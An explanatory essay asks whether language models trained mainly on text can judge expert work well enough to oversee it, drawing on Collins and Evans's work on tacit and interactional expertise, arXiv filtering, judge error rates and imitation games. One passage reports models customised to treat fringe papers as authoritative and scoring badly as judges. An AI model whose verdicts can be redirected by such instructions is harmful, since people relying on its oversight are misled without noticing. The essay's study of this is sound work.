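# Can models trained mainly on text judge expert work well enough to oversee it?

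## Kinds of expertise and what overseeing an expert requires

A physics journal receives a paper about a new gravitational-wave detector, an instrument that detects tiny stretches of space by bouncing laser light between distant mirrors. The editor sends it to a reviewer who knows the subject well but has never built a detector. The reviewer has to decide whether the claimed sensitivity is believable and whether the authors have overlooked some source of noise. Peer reviewers have rarely practised what they judge, as Harry Collins observed in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016), and the managers of large projects choose between technologies without doing much of the technical work themselves. Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, spent more than forty years among gravitational-wave physicists. He and his colleague Robert Evans supplied most of the vocabulary for discussing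 such cases.

Language models now do this kind of work too, grading answers, reviewing papers and checking the output of other AI systems. They have processed far more physics text than any reviewer could read, but they have no hands-on experience of laboratory tasks such as aligning a mirror. Whether anyone should rely on their judgments depends partly on what judging expert work requires, which sociologists had debated for decades before language models arrived.

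### What experts know and have not written down

Tacit knowledge, a term from the physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge a person uses without having put it into words, and perhaps without being able to. In the last decades of the twentieth century, for example, physicists in Moscow reported that their sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, kept ringing for longer than Western laboratories thought possible. The result mattered because designers were considering sapphire mirrors for the next generation of those same detectors, according to Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014). Western groups took about twenty years to repeat the measurement, and Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The Moscow group hung its crystal from a Chinese silk thread lubricated with pig grease. The exact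 technique was too subtle to describe, and the Western groups succeeded only after a Glasgow team had visited Moscow and a Moscow physicist had visited Glasgow.

Collins later decided that "tacit" had been used for three different things. One is relational tacit knowledge, which somebody could tell but has not told. Collins calls it "tacit for no deep reason" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. A laboratory may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what the listener needs to hear. Much of what the builders of an early type of laser had to learn from one another was relational. The silk thread and the grease can be described in one sentence, so they are relational too.

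Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. Monoskop's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a page summarising Collins's 2010 book of that name, gives the example of balancing on a bicycle, which people can do but cannot describe. The right touch in greasing a thread is probably somatic too. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, as the rules of a language do, and a person picks it up by living in that community. In Collins's example of a master baker, a machine can take over much of the kneading and baking, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what bakers and their customers count as a good loaf.

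Most real skills mix all three kinds of knowledge, and they feel alike to the person who has them. The differences matter a lot to a judge, though. Someone may eventually write relational knowledge down, and a judge can then learn it by reading. Somatic knowledge may matter less to a judge who has to assess a result but not produce it. Collective knowledge is harder to do without, because whether work is good enough depends on a community's standards. It is also the kind that Collins thinks nobody can put into words, at least for the foreseeable future.

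### Doing the work, talking about it, and knowing whom to ignore

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field: to build the detector, run the analysis or write the theory. People who have it are the field's practitioners. Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a field, gained by talking with its practitioners, without the ability to do the work. Collins coined the term after finding that he could hold technical conversations with gravitational-wave physicists although he had never done any of their physics. (He and Evans later stretched it to cover practitioners too, since they also speak the language, and renamed the pure talkers "special interactional experts". The older, narrower sense is the useful one for thinking about oversight.)

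Collins thinks this fluency supports sound technical judgment as well as good conversation. His argument starts from how big science divides its labour. A newcomer to gravitational-wave physics learns one or two practical specialties. The person who designs mirror suspensions does not write the data analysis, and understands it by talking with the people who do. So most of what any practitioner knows about the field as a whole is already interactional, and an outsider who has had years of the same talk is "not much worse off than the novice". Collins also sat in on committees that make technical decisions, including high-level ones at the US National Science Foundation. He saw people discuss the results of calculations and experiments there, but not carry any out. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, concluded that peer review would be impossible without interactional expertise.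 They also offered a bolder conjecture, the strong interactional hypothesis, that talk alone could in principle enable someone to match practitioners in any test that uses only language.

Not all physicists have been persuaded. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book, argued that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist fluent in the specialists' language. The reviewer thought that the physicist's mathematics and experience with data and instruments would count for more than a qualitative grasp of what the specialists find important. This seems right for faults such as a botched calculation, but doubtful for others. The sociologist might know, for example, that the specialists have worried for years about a noise source that the paper never mentions.

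People can also be competent without being fluent. After the Chernobyl accident, British government scientists advised sheep farmers in Cumbria on managing contaminated flocks. The farmers knew how sheep behave on those hills, but the scientists had framed the problem as one of isotopes and soils and did not see that this knowledge was relevant. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) treats this as a technical mistake about whose expertise the problem needed. A judge who judged competence by fluency in radiation science would have made the same mistake.

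The same paper describes another ability, domain-specific discrimination, which is practitioners' non-technical knowledge of whom and what in their field to take seriously. They need it because experiments cannot always settle a dispute. If one laboratory sees an effect and another does not, each can say that the other did the experiment badly, and the disputed result is often the only evidence of how well anyone did it. Scientists then rely on what they know about each other. The physicists Collins studied considered factors such as whether they had worked with the experimenter before, the experimenter's history of failures, how the results were presented, the prestige of the university, and nationality.

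The sapphire story shows why that list should make anyone uneasy. The Western laboratories' failure to match the Moscow figure added to mistrust of a measurement that later proved repeatable. Still, practitioners could hardly get through their reading without some filter of this kind. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection whose early claims the field had long rejected, published a paper linking his old signals to gamma-ray bursts. Specialists ignored it, but it appeared in print like any other paper, and a person who only reads the literature has no obvious way to tell which papers the community finds credible. Collins and Evans treat the ability to tell, without formal explanation, as a test of interactional expertise.

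### Why judging downwards is easier

Collins and his co-authors use the term "downward discrimination" for spotting people who know less than oneself, which takes surprisingly little knowledge. Their example is a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. Anyone with a little school science can reject that argument without training in plant genetics.

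Someone judging work weaker than their own can find errors by comparing it with what they already know. This method breaks down for stronger work, where a discrepancy may be an error in the work or a gap in the judge's own knowledge, and the two look the same to the judge. An unfamiliar step in a proof, for example, may be a mistake or an advance. The psychologist David Dunning calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator" and argues that people often fail to recognise high competence or genius in those around them.

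Some expert work is far easier to check than to produce. For example, a computer can verify every line of a formal proof that it could not have found. Results help too, since a weak chess player can identify the stronger of two masters by looking at who wins. When outsiders can neither check the work nor see its results, they mostly judge the experts instead. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster 2013), a guide for Australian parliamentarians, recommends asking which experts most of their peers agree with, what interests they have and what their track records are. These questions help outsiders decide *whom* to believe, though the guide concedes that none of them is free of problems. They help least with new work by unknown people, who have no track record to consult.

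### What a language model has learned from

Developers build current language models in stages. In the first stage, a very large neural network learns only from what people have written down. At each point in a huge body of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the one that actually came next. (Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct word or fragment.) The next line of a derivation in a physics paper depends on the physics, so a network that predicts such papers well has to learn a good deal of their content.

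In the later stages of training, developers pay people, including specialists such as doctors and programmers, to write good answers, and train the model to imitate them. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. This brings back the difficulty of judging work that is beyond one's own expertise, because a rater who knows less than the answer requires may reward polish. Finally, the model attempts large numbers of problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

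That last stage is a form of outcome feedback, meaning information about how things turned out that is used to train or correct a judge. So a model "trained mainly on text" has learned from more than experts' writing, and in programming it has had something like practice. But this feedback is much easier to get in some fields than in others. Running a program's tests takes seconds, while it may take a decade to learn whether a detector design was a good idea.

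Collins doubts that any of this replaces being part of a scientific community. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that models lack experts' sense of what not to read. They told a set of models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked for a write-up suitable for a physics journal. The reported detection is impossible for two reasons. Neutron stars cannot exceed about 2.5 solar masses, and a system containing so heavy a black hole would give a signal too low in frequency for LIGO's search. One or two models noticed the first problem and none noticed the second. This is weaker evidence about reviewing than it looks, because the prompt asked the models to write up the finding without asking whether it was true.

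In their main demonstration, the team gave customised versions of GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, ten papers each from viXra, an online archive of fringe science, and instructed them to treat those papers as authoritative. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On questions about gravitational waves and a constant of atomic physics, the standard version scored between 6 and 10, and the customised versions scored 2 at most. The standard version therefore sided with mainstream physics on settled questions, which is at least part of domain-specific discrimination. The low scores show that the customised versions followed their instructions, but not whether they could have told good papers from bad if asked. This is a practical problem for oversight because whoever writes the instructions can change what such a judge takes seriously, and a reader from outside the field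 would probably not notice.

### The separate jobs inside oversight

"Can it judge expert work?" is too coarse a question, because overseeing an expert involves several jobs that lean on different knowledge. For the detector paper, they would be:

- finding errors, such as a wrong sign or a noise source left out of the budget;
- grading overall quality, which means weighing the faults against the merits by the field's standards;
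- ranking good work against excellent work, when both papers are correct and one of them matters far more;
- deciding what deserves attention, before anyone has read the paper closely;
- knowing when to defer to somebody better placed to decide.

Of the tasks involved in overseeing an expert, finding errors is the easiest for an outsider, because a single checkable mistake can settle the matter no matter who points it out. Grading draws on collective knowledge, such as a baker's sense of what makes an acceptable loaf. Judging someone more expert than oneself is hardest when ranking good work against excellent work. Deciding what deserves attention requires the ability to make distinctions specific to the field.

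The last job is easy to overlook. In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the project enough about noise to justify building detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish said that the prototype had already brought noise down to the required level and that the extra length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same optical configuration as the big machines would. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring new noise, but he classed it as "technical" noise, tedious to remove and no threat to the design. Collins had found a real gap, but he thought the decision about how much it mattered should stay with Barish, who had to act on it and answer for it. A model that raises good objections may be as badly placed as Collins was to judge how much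 they matter.

### Measuring a judge

Two numbers describe how well a judge finds errors. The miss rate is the share of flawed work that the judge passes, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound work that the judge flags. Both are needed because a judge can get a false alarm rate of zero by approving everything, or a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything.

The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a judge misses 25% of flawed papers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Among 100 papers of which 20 are flawed, it catches 15 and wrongly flags 8, so about two flags in three are right. Among 1,000 papers of which 20 are flawed, it still catches 15 but wrongly flags 98, so only about one flag in eight is right, and someone has to read all 113 flagged papers. A test on a batch with many planted errors can therefore make a judge look much more useful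 than it will be in daily work.

Calculating both rates requires knowing which papers are flawed. For overall quality there is usually no such answer key, so researchers compare the judge with experts instead, and experts disagree with one another. The rate at which experts agree is the human ceiling, and a judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without it. If two specialists give the same verdict on 65% of papers, a model that matches a specialist on 63% does about as well as a second specialist would.

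"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for the agreement between experts, because a judge can agree with each expert more closely than the experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert's score is the paper's true merit plus an error that is independent of the other experts' errors and similar in size. If two experts' scores correlate at *r*, a judge who knew the true merit exactly would correlate with either of them at √*r*. When *r* is 0.36, that is 0.6. A judge can also reach 0.36 without understanding the work, by tracking something superficial that experts reward, such as good prose. Matching the experts is therefore a reason to test the judge further, ideally on cases where the truth came out later.

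The standard for "good enough" should be the reviewers who are actually available. For the detector paper, that means a reviewer who has never built a detector and reads the paper between other duties, not a panel of the world's best detector builders with a month to review it. A model that missed 40% of serious errors would be a poor replacement for the panel, but it could still improve on a reviewer who missed half. It could also help that reviewer if the two missed different errors. If they missed the same ones, adding the model would mostly increase confidence in the review rather than catch more errors.

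## Theoretical arguments on whether language alone can carry expert judgment

A language model learns about detectors mostly from text, much as a reviewer who has never built one learns about them mostly from other people's talk. The dispute over whether anyone can understand a practice without taking part in it began as an argument about computers, decades before computers could hold a conversation.

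### Madeleine and the talking lion

In his 1967 paper "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent", the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that people understand the world by moving around in it and using what they find there, and that their concepts grow out of this activity. Ludwig Wittgenstein had remarked that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it, and Dreyfus thought the lion's body explained why. Lions' knees do not bend the way ours do, so lions would have no use for our concept of a chair, and a computer with no body would be in a similar position.

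Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. Madeleine had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not perform simple physical tasks, yet according to Sacks she spoke fluently. She had learned by talking with the people who looked after her. Lenat argued that if she could learn this way with so little use of her body, a computer could too.

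In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) sided with Lenat on this point but thought that Lenat and Dreyfus were arguing about different things. He agreed with Dreyfus that a community's language depends on its members' bodies and what they do with them, since nobody would talk about tennis if nobody could play it. But he argued that one person can learn that language from the players without ever holding a racket. On this view, a lion cub that was capable of conversation and grew up among humans would learn to talk about chairs as we do, even though its knees are different from ours.

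Collins still thought computers would fail, but for a different reason. He thought nobody could socialise them, meaning they could not pick up a community's ways by living in it.

### The strong interactional hypothesis

Collins and Evans turned the claim about individuals into a refutable conjecture. They proposed that a person with only interactional expertise in a field can, in principle, become so fluent in its language that no test using language alone could tell them from a "full-blown contributory expert".

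The conjecture is about what is possible "in principle", meaning the best that anyone could achieve with enough time and access, so a science journalist's mistakes do not count against it. It is also about fluency, and a fluent person might still judge badly. Collins makes a separate claim about judgment in *Interactional Imogen* (2020), where he holds that a field's language contains enough practical understanding for fluent speakers to make practical judgments as good as practitioners' own. His main support is that people do run technical projects without doing the technical work. The claim about judgment is the one that matters for oversight, and it could be false even if a person matched practitioners' answers to every question in an interview.

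Even the claim about fluency is hard to test. If someone who learned a field by talking to practitioners fails a test, defenders can reply that she had not heard enough talk, and if she passes, sceptics can reply that she also learned by watching or by handling the equipment. A failure would be decisive only if she had had every opportunity to learn from practitioners, and a success only if she had learned from language alone. Collins and Evans admit that such people are rare, and that Madeleine's case is weak evidence because Sacks was not investigating this question. They did not really believe the hypothesis when they began testing it on blind people in 2007, and the results surprised them.

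If a model trained only on text judged expert work well, its success would be closer to decisive evidence that language alone can carry expert judgment than any human's could be, because the model could not have learned by watching. If it failed, defenders of the hypothesis could blame its training, which included a great deal of writing but hardly any conversation.

In 2015 Collins and Evans added in a footnote that the hypothesis needed modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops. In 2020 Collins wrote that a learner needs, among other things, a human brain that has developed normally, perseverance, a spoken language about the practice, and access to the people who speak it. He also withdrew some of his support for Lenat. Cats and dogs raised in human homes get as much company as a baby does but never learn to talk. Madeleine could learn because she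 had inherited a brain that evolved along with human bodies and speech. A computer has not inherited such a brain, so her case proves less about computers than Lenat thought. Collins left open whether engineers could build an equivalent.

Language models converse fluently without an evolved brain, so a machine doesn't need one to become fluent in a language. Lacking one may still limit what the machine understands, but the comparison with pets gives no reason to think so, because pets never become fluent.

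Collins's requirement that there be a spoken language about the practice has held up better. His example is front-line combat. Soldiers are reluctant to describe the worst of it to people who were not there, so outsiders cannot learn what it is like by listening. The same would be true of a laboratory where everyone greases the thread correctly but nobody mentions it.

### Objections from the body, the workshop and the classroom

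The philosopher Evan Selinger accepted that Collins's evidence was valuable, but denied that Madeleine lacked a body in the sense that matters. She had a front and a back, and she could feel movement and gravity. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), a four-part exchange, he argued that she could build on these to understand activities she had never tried. For example, someone told that a mirror is swinging on its suspension can draw on having felt things swing. Dreyfus thought this was not enough, and by Collins's account his position forced him to claim that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level.

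Collins replied that non-players have fronts and backs too, so having such a body cannot be what a coach gains by playing. Collins also argued that if people could extrapolate freely from one activity to another, anyone who could do one thing would understand everything, and there would be no specialists. These are good answers about humans, but Collins concedes that they do not settle the matter for computers, because a computer without a robot body has none of these senses and may need them. If Selinger is right, models should do worse on judgments that depend on physical intuition, such as whether a clamp will slip, than on judgments about statistics.

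Another critic, Ribeiro, found that people who were more deeply immersed in practical work understood it better. Collins and Evans thought this bore only weakly on their hypothesis, since people who spend longer at the work also hear more talk about it. They proposed assuming that physical involvement helps by giving access to conversation, unless critics prove otherwise. They are right that the two are confounded, but this also means the finding can't show that conversation is what helps, and putting the burden of proof on critics isn't evidence that it is. Collins has since granted that watching and taking part almost certainly make learning quicker and easier. That is a large concession in practice, because most reviewers have limited time to learn a field, and what they could learn in principle from forty years of conversation is little use to an editor.

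Collins and Evans disagreed with Goddiksen, whose criticisms appeared in 2014, partly over what counts as learning a field's language. They objected that Goddiksen let ordinary classroom education count. A teaching assistant, they said, has expertise in science as teachers present it, which is far from frontier research. Goddiksen also challenged their view that interactional expertise is parasitic, meaning that someone who can talk about a field but doesn't practice it will lose or distort its language without regular contact with people who do. If Collins and Evans are right on both counts, models have a problem, because much of the physics they are trained on is classroom physics. A model whose training stopped a year ago is also like someone who has stopped visiting the laboratory, unless it is given newer material.

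Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, argued that the concept was unnecessarily restrictive. To bring more kinds of people into scientific decisions, they returned to an early definition that required only enough expertise to interact interestingly with practitioners. Collins and Evans responded with the example of parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. Those parents had an enormous stake in the question, but they could not tell which papers specialists had stopped taking seriously. A loose definition may be right for deciding who deserves a hearing, but it doesn't help in choosing a judge, because language models can already interact interestingly with specialists and their verdicts may still be wrong.

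### Why models might learn things late

By 2024 Collins had decided that language models came much closer to socialisation than earlier AI had, and he revised his criticism. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) compares research groups with families. Both are small, their members trust one another, and they limit what a newcomer hears until the newcomer has a stable picture of the world. A model, by contrast, starts by reading everything. Collins imagines a newborn who can read and who grows up with the internet instead of a family. This child would not form a stable picture either, so Collins thinks the problem is the upbringing and would remain even if the model were conscious.

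An anonymous referee thought the paper was out of date before it appeared, because a newer version of ChatGPT had not repeated an error the paper used as an example, an invented list of Collins's books. Collins replied in print that if someone really had fixed the fault, he wanted to know how, because the mechanism would show what had replaced socialisation. He also admitted that he had not kept up with the latest technical developments.

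In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that models should be reliable on settled science but unreliable at the frontier, where there is little or nothing to read. A new scientific idea starts as conversation among a few people, often standing next to the apparatus. What survives their arguments moves into emails, then preprints and journals, and eventually textbooks. Models learn from the written stages of this process.

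Their example is the early type of laser whose builders had so much to learn from one another. It fired a fast high-voltage pulse from a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood this heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the top electrode, and their lasers did not work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its arrangement, in which the capacitor hung upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode. This kept the lead short. A longer lead has more inductance, which resists changes in current and so slows the pulse. Builders could copy the frame without knowing this, and the explanation became common knowledge only later.

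A reviewer who had only the diagram could easily have approved a laser that would not fire. But any electronics textbook explains the relation between inductance and current, and a reader who knew about fast pulses might have asked how long the lead was without visiting anyone. Text about neighbouring subjects can sometimes make up for a lack of discussion of the subject itself. Models are trained on more text about neighbouring subjects than any specialist has read, so they should be unusually good at using it this way.

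### Two papers that specialists ignored

The main evidence for the argument about timing is a survey that Collins published in 2014. He sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor and asked whether they would follow it up. The paper argued that standard detectors, in which the laser light travels through a vacuum, could not detect the waves. One physicist called it professionally done and said its author knew how to write a scientific paper, but none of the physicists chose to study it further.

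Collins compiled eight reasons. The physicists had never heard of the journal, the author, or this or any similar article by him. The author had little record of scientific accomplishment, and the journal and the paper kept citing the same small circle of people. The style was off in a way that was hard to specify. The paper also looked like typical anti-relativity crankery, a cause long "past its sell-by date". Collins added the remaining reason from his own knowledge of the field, which was that physicists learn in training what to pay attention to and ignore the rest.

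Collins and Thorne conclude that these criteria are almost entirely tacit and that people acquire them through talk. That seems too strong, because five of the eight concern the journal, the author's record and the pattern of citations, which a computer can look up. Someone still has to decide how much self-citation is too much, and Collins and Thorne joke that their own paper might break such a rule. But Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017), in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, report that the automated screening at arXiv, the site where physicists post papers before publication, would have flagged the paper used in the survey. *Automating the Horae* (2016) also reports that arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, acknowledged that its system flags outdated topics. The physicists surveyed would almost certainly never have come across the paper if Collins had not sent it to them,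 so their answers show how they would justify ignoring it, but perhaps not how they come to ignore such papers in ordinary life.

Collins and Thorne also object that a machine doing this sorting would rule out new ideas from the start if it relied on the statistics of past writing. But physicists also rule out new ideas when they dismiss work because they have never heard of the author, and one of the physicists acknowledged the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Unlike such a machine, though, physicists will briefly consider even a wild idea from a respected colleague, as they did when Weber claimed that his type of detector was orders of magnitude more sensitive than anyone had believed.

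By 1996, other researchers in Weber's field had stopped paying attention to his work. When Collins asked about Weber's paper on gamma-ray bursts, he found that nobody else in the field had read it, although its claims would have deserved a Nobel Prize if correct. Ginsparg later ran the paper through the arXiv filter, which did not flag it.

One part of the filter compares the technical words in a paper with the vocabulary of existing research communities. The other ignores the content and looks at how the author uses the most common words, which is a good marker of who belongs to a community. In the year to July 2015, arXiv's human moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions. Ginsparg compared the filter's results with their final decisions and found that it had flagged 88% of the rejected papers it could process. The true miss rate is probably higher than the remaining 12%, because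 arXiv generally posts unflagged papers without further review, so moderators seldom get the chance to reject a bad paper that the filter misses.

It is not surprising that Weber's paper got through, since he had founded the field and wrote like a member of it. What the filter lacked was his reputation. That was not a secret known only to people in the room, however. Most specialists had stopped believing his detections by about 1975, and Collins made the controversy the central case study of a book in 1985. The episode shows that the text of a paper need not reveal its standing. It is weaker evidence that the standing stays out of print. (It is also useless as a test of current models, which can read about Weber in Collins's many accounts of him.)

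The same team tried the filter on other papers, including one from 1989 that reported signals in Rome and Maryland around the time of a supernova. The paper implied that 2,400 times the mass of the sun had turned entirely into gravitational waves, which is far more than any exploding star contains. Again the filter did not flag the paper as fringe, but a reader who knows some astrophysics could be suspicious of it without hearing any gossip.

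A 1978 paper on acoustics is better evidence for Collins's side. Luis Reyes-Galindo, a physicist before he turned to sociology, had cited it in a paper with his co-authors. It had appeared in a highly ranked journal and had plenty of citations, and the senior co-author had published in acoustics himself. A referee told them that it belonged to a "silly polemic" of the 1970s and that citing it might restart the argument. The arXiv filter would have accepted it as normal. A careful outsider would have seen none of the usual warning signs, and Reyes-Galindo had seen none either, though he was a physicist who had worked in a nearby field.

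### What more access could change

In the acoustics case, the referee supplied the missing knowledge in a written report that named the suspect paper, explained what was wrong with it and recommended older work by Lord Rayleigh instead. Journals hold enormous numbers of such reports, most of them confidential. A model trained on a field's reports would have thousands of examples of practitioners exercising domain-specific discrimination.

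Emails are harder to learn from. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017) describes how Collins followed the physicists' messages in September 2015, when the first real signal appeared. From two days of traffic he kept 104 emails by 45 people, of whom he roughly knew 20. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could follow the words but often could not tell how seriously to take them. When he told one physicist that an argument seemed weird, the physicist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird given who had made it.

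A model that received only those 104 emails would be no better off than Collins. Twenty years of the group's correspondence would give it a record of how earlier arguments from the same people had turned out, which is a good part of what Collins had lost. Some of it would still be missing, because people say things about their colleagues over dinner that they would not put in an email.

Software developers leave a much fuller record. The history of a shared program often contains the proposed change, the reviewers' objections and the later reversal if something broke, all written down at the time. Records of what experts do may also contain knowledge that the experts cannot state. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models wrote out know-how that they had drawn from experts' behaviour. This did more than the experts' own explanations to improve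 people's decisions and help narrow the gap between novices and experts. By Collins's definitions, knowledge that a model can put into words was already relational, so this finding has no bearing on collective knowledge.

Collins and Thorne can imagine a model placed among gravitational-wave physicists picking up understanding from their conversation, as Collins did. It would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but so does Collins. They worry that a model that learned from everybody's speech would lack the boundary a scientific group maintains by controlling who joins its conversations. This objection concerns how people choose the speech a model learns from, and a laboratory could partly meet it by training a model on recordings of its own meetings. It does not support their larger conclusion that the technology will never exceed human understanding.

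That conclusion must also account for models that learn from results. Collins's 2024 account covers training on text and on human ratings, but it leaves out training language models on problems that a computer can mark. Collins and Thorne accept that training methods can improve models, but hold that models still fail as soon as a question is new to the written record, and they support this with altered versions of familiar puzzles. In November 2026, however, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, so the written record held no earlier proof to copy. The community around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

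Collins and Thorne could reply that mathematics is a "hypernormal" science, a category they exempt from their argument. In these sciences, researchers agree so completely about procedures that progress means solving set puzzles and is limited by time and resources, not creativity. They give molecular biology as an example. Mathematicians do agree about what counts as a proof, but it is odd to call a problem they failed to solve for 167 years a set puzzle. Collins and Thorne also say that any field in which computers produce new knowledge must be close to hypernormal. Under that rule, no success by a machine could count as evidence against their argument.

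A more useful distinction is whether anyone can easily check the results. Gravitational-wave physicists rely on reputations when experiments cannot settle their disputes. Programmers who can run tests on code, and models trained on those tests, have much less need to know who wrote it. Such checks have limits even in mathematics, because a proof checker does not distinguish trivial theorems from deep ones. A new detector design may produce no results to check for ten years, and until then reviewers have to rely on the kind of judgment that physicists still pass on largely by talking.

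## Imitation-game experiments with human specialists

Collins and Evans test whether talking with insiders can make an outsider fluent by asking other insiders to identify the outsider. They borrowed the method from a parlour game in which a hidden man and woman answer written questions, both claiming to be the woman, and the other players try to work out which one is lying. Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on the same game, with a computer as one of the hidden players. In Collins and Evans's Cardiff version, all the players are human, and the pretenders differ in how much contact they have had with the group.

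### How the game works

*A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) describes an imitation game with three participants who cannot see one another. The judge and the "non-pretender" both belong to the group under study, for example blind people, and the non-pretender answers naturally. The "pretender" comes from outside the group and answers as if they were a member.

The judge types a question, and both hidden players reply by text. Judges can ask whatever they like for as long as they like, but they typically ask six to eight questions (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, *The Modified Imitation Game*, 2021). At the end, the judge says which player they think is the impostor and why. The researchers also record how certain the judge was and how many questions it took (Reisz, *Imitation of life*, Times Higher Education, 2011).

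A problem with this design is that the pretender succeeds whenever the judge fails. A judge who asks dull questions makes every pretender look like an insider. Collins met a related problem in the late 1980s, when he tried to show that women were better than men at spotting men pretending to be women. He found no difference, which he and Evans later blamed partly on a noisy design. In a better version of the game, judges of both sexes caught pretenders more often than chance would predict.

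Researchers therefore run the game in two directions. In the "chance condition", the pretenders have spent their lives among the judge's group, and Collins and Evans expect the judge to do no better than guess. In the "identify condition", the pretenders have had little contact with the judge's group, and the judge should be able to identify them. This second condition is the control, because if judges fail there as well, the game is not measuring anything.

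### Colour, pitch and sight

In 2004 Collins and Evans began their first experiments on interactional expertise, using colour blindness and perfect pitch (the ability to recognise a musical note without a reference). Colour-blind people grow up hearing others talk about red and green. In the chance condition they pretended to have normal colour vision, and in the identify condition people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind. With perfect pitch, the minority has the extra ability. People with perfect pitch pretended to lack it in the chance condition, and people without it pretended to have it in the identify condition.

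Testing both traits helps to separate the effect of talking with a group from the effect of sharing its perceptions. If passing required having had the relevant experience, colour-blind people should have failed. If it required only conversation, both minorities should have passed, since both live among the majority. The results favoured the conversation explanation. In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) reported that judges could not distinguish people who were well socialised in a group's language from people who also had the practical experience, but could pick out those who were not well socialised. The experiments used few participants, however, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

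The result was more striking in the tests with people who had been blind from a very early age. In Collins's account, blind players passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted players passed as blind 13% of the time. A judge who guessed would pick the wrong person half the time, so the 86% probably includes judges who could not decide. These groups were also small. Arsal and colleagues add that some people played several roles, and that the analysis treated their results as independent. Someone who had answered questions as a genuine blind player could use what they had learned when they became a judge. The gap is probably too large for these problems to explain, but its margin of error is wider than it would be if every game were independent.

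Other research suggests that blind people learn a lot about sight from talk. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which Judy Kim and colleagues compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. The blind participants had developed a rich understanding of colour through language alone.

Rodrigo Ribeiro, a co-author of the 2006 experiments, and his colleague Lima later argued that the game measures judges more than pretenders. Colour-blind judges know that other people wrongly believe they read traffic lights by the position of the lamps, so they can expose a pretender by asking about traffic lights. Judges with normal colour vision have rarely had to consider what is distinctive about their own experience, and struggle to invent such a question. The lopsided results might therefore come from the judges' questions rather than the pretenders'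 answers.

Collins and Evans conceded that all three players affect the outcome. They replied that the colour-blind judges could only have learned what others believe by talking with them, which is again interactional expertise, and that pretenders still have to give plausible answers. The first reply is good, but the second is weaker because it is easy to give a plausible answer to a bad question.

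Arsal and colleagues did not let the judges ask questions. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe aloud how they would cross a road at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges went through the 32 transcripts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people from a university participant pool who rarely mixed with blind people, and 39 sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around and had done so for 13 years on average.

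The results are in units of *d′*, which measures how far apart genuine and faked accounts seem to the judge, relative to the noise in the judge's impressions. Guessing gives a *d′* of zero. A judge with no bias towards either answer is right in a fraction Φ(*d′*/2) of verdicts, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The percentages in the table come from that formula.

| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
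|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

Sighted judges caught blind people pretending to be sighted here, contrary to the earlier result. That fits Ribeiro and Lima's objection, since these judges didn't have to think of a good question. But a single uninterrupted description may also be harder to fake than a series of short answers, so the result doesn't prove them right.

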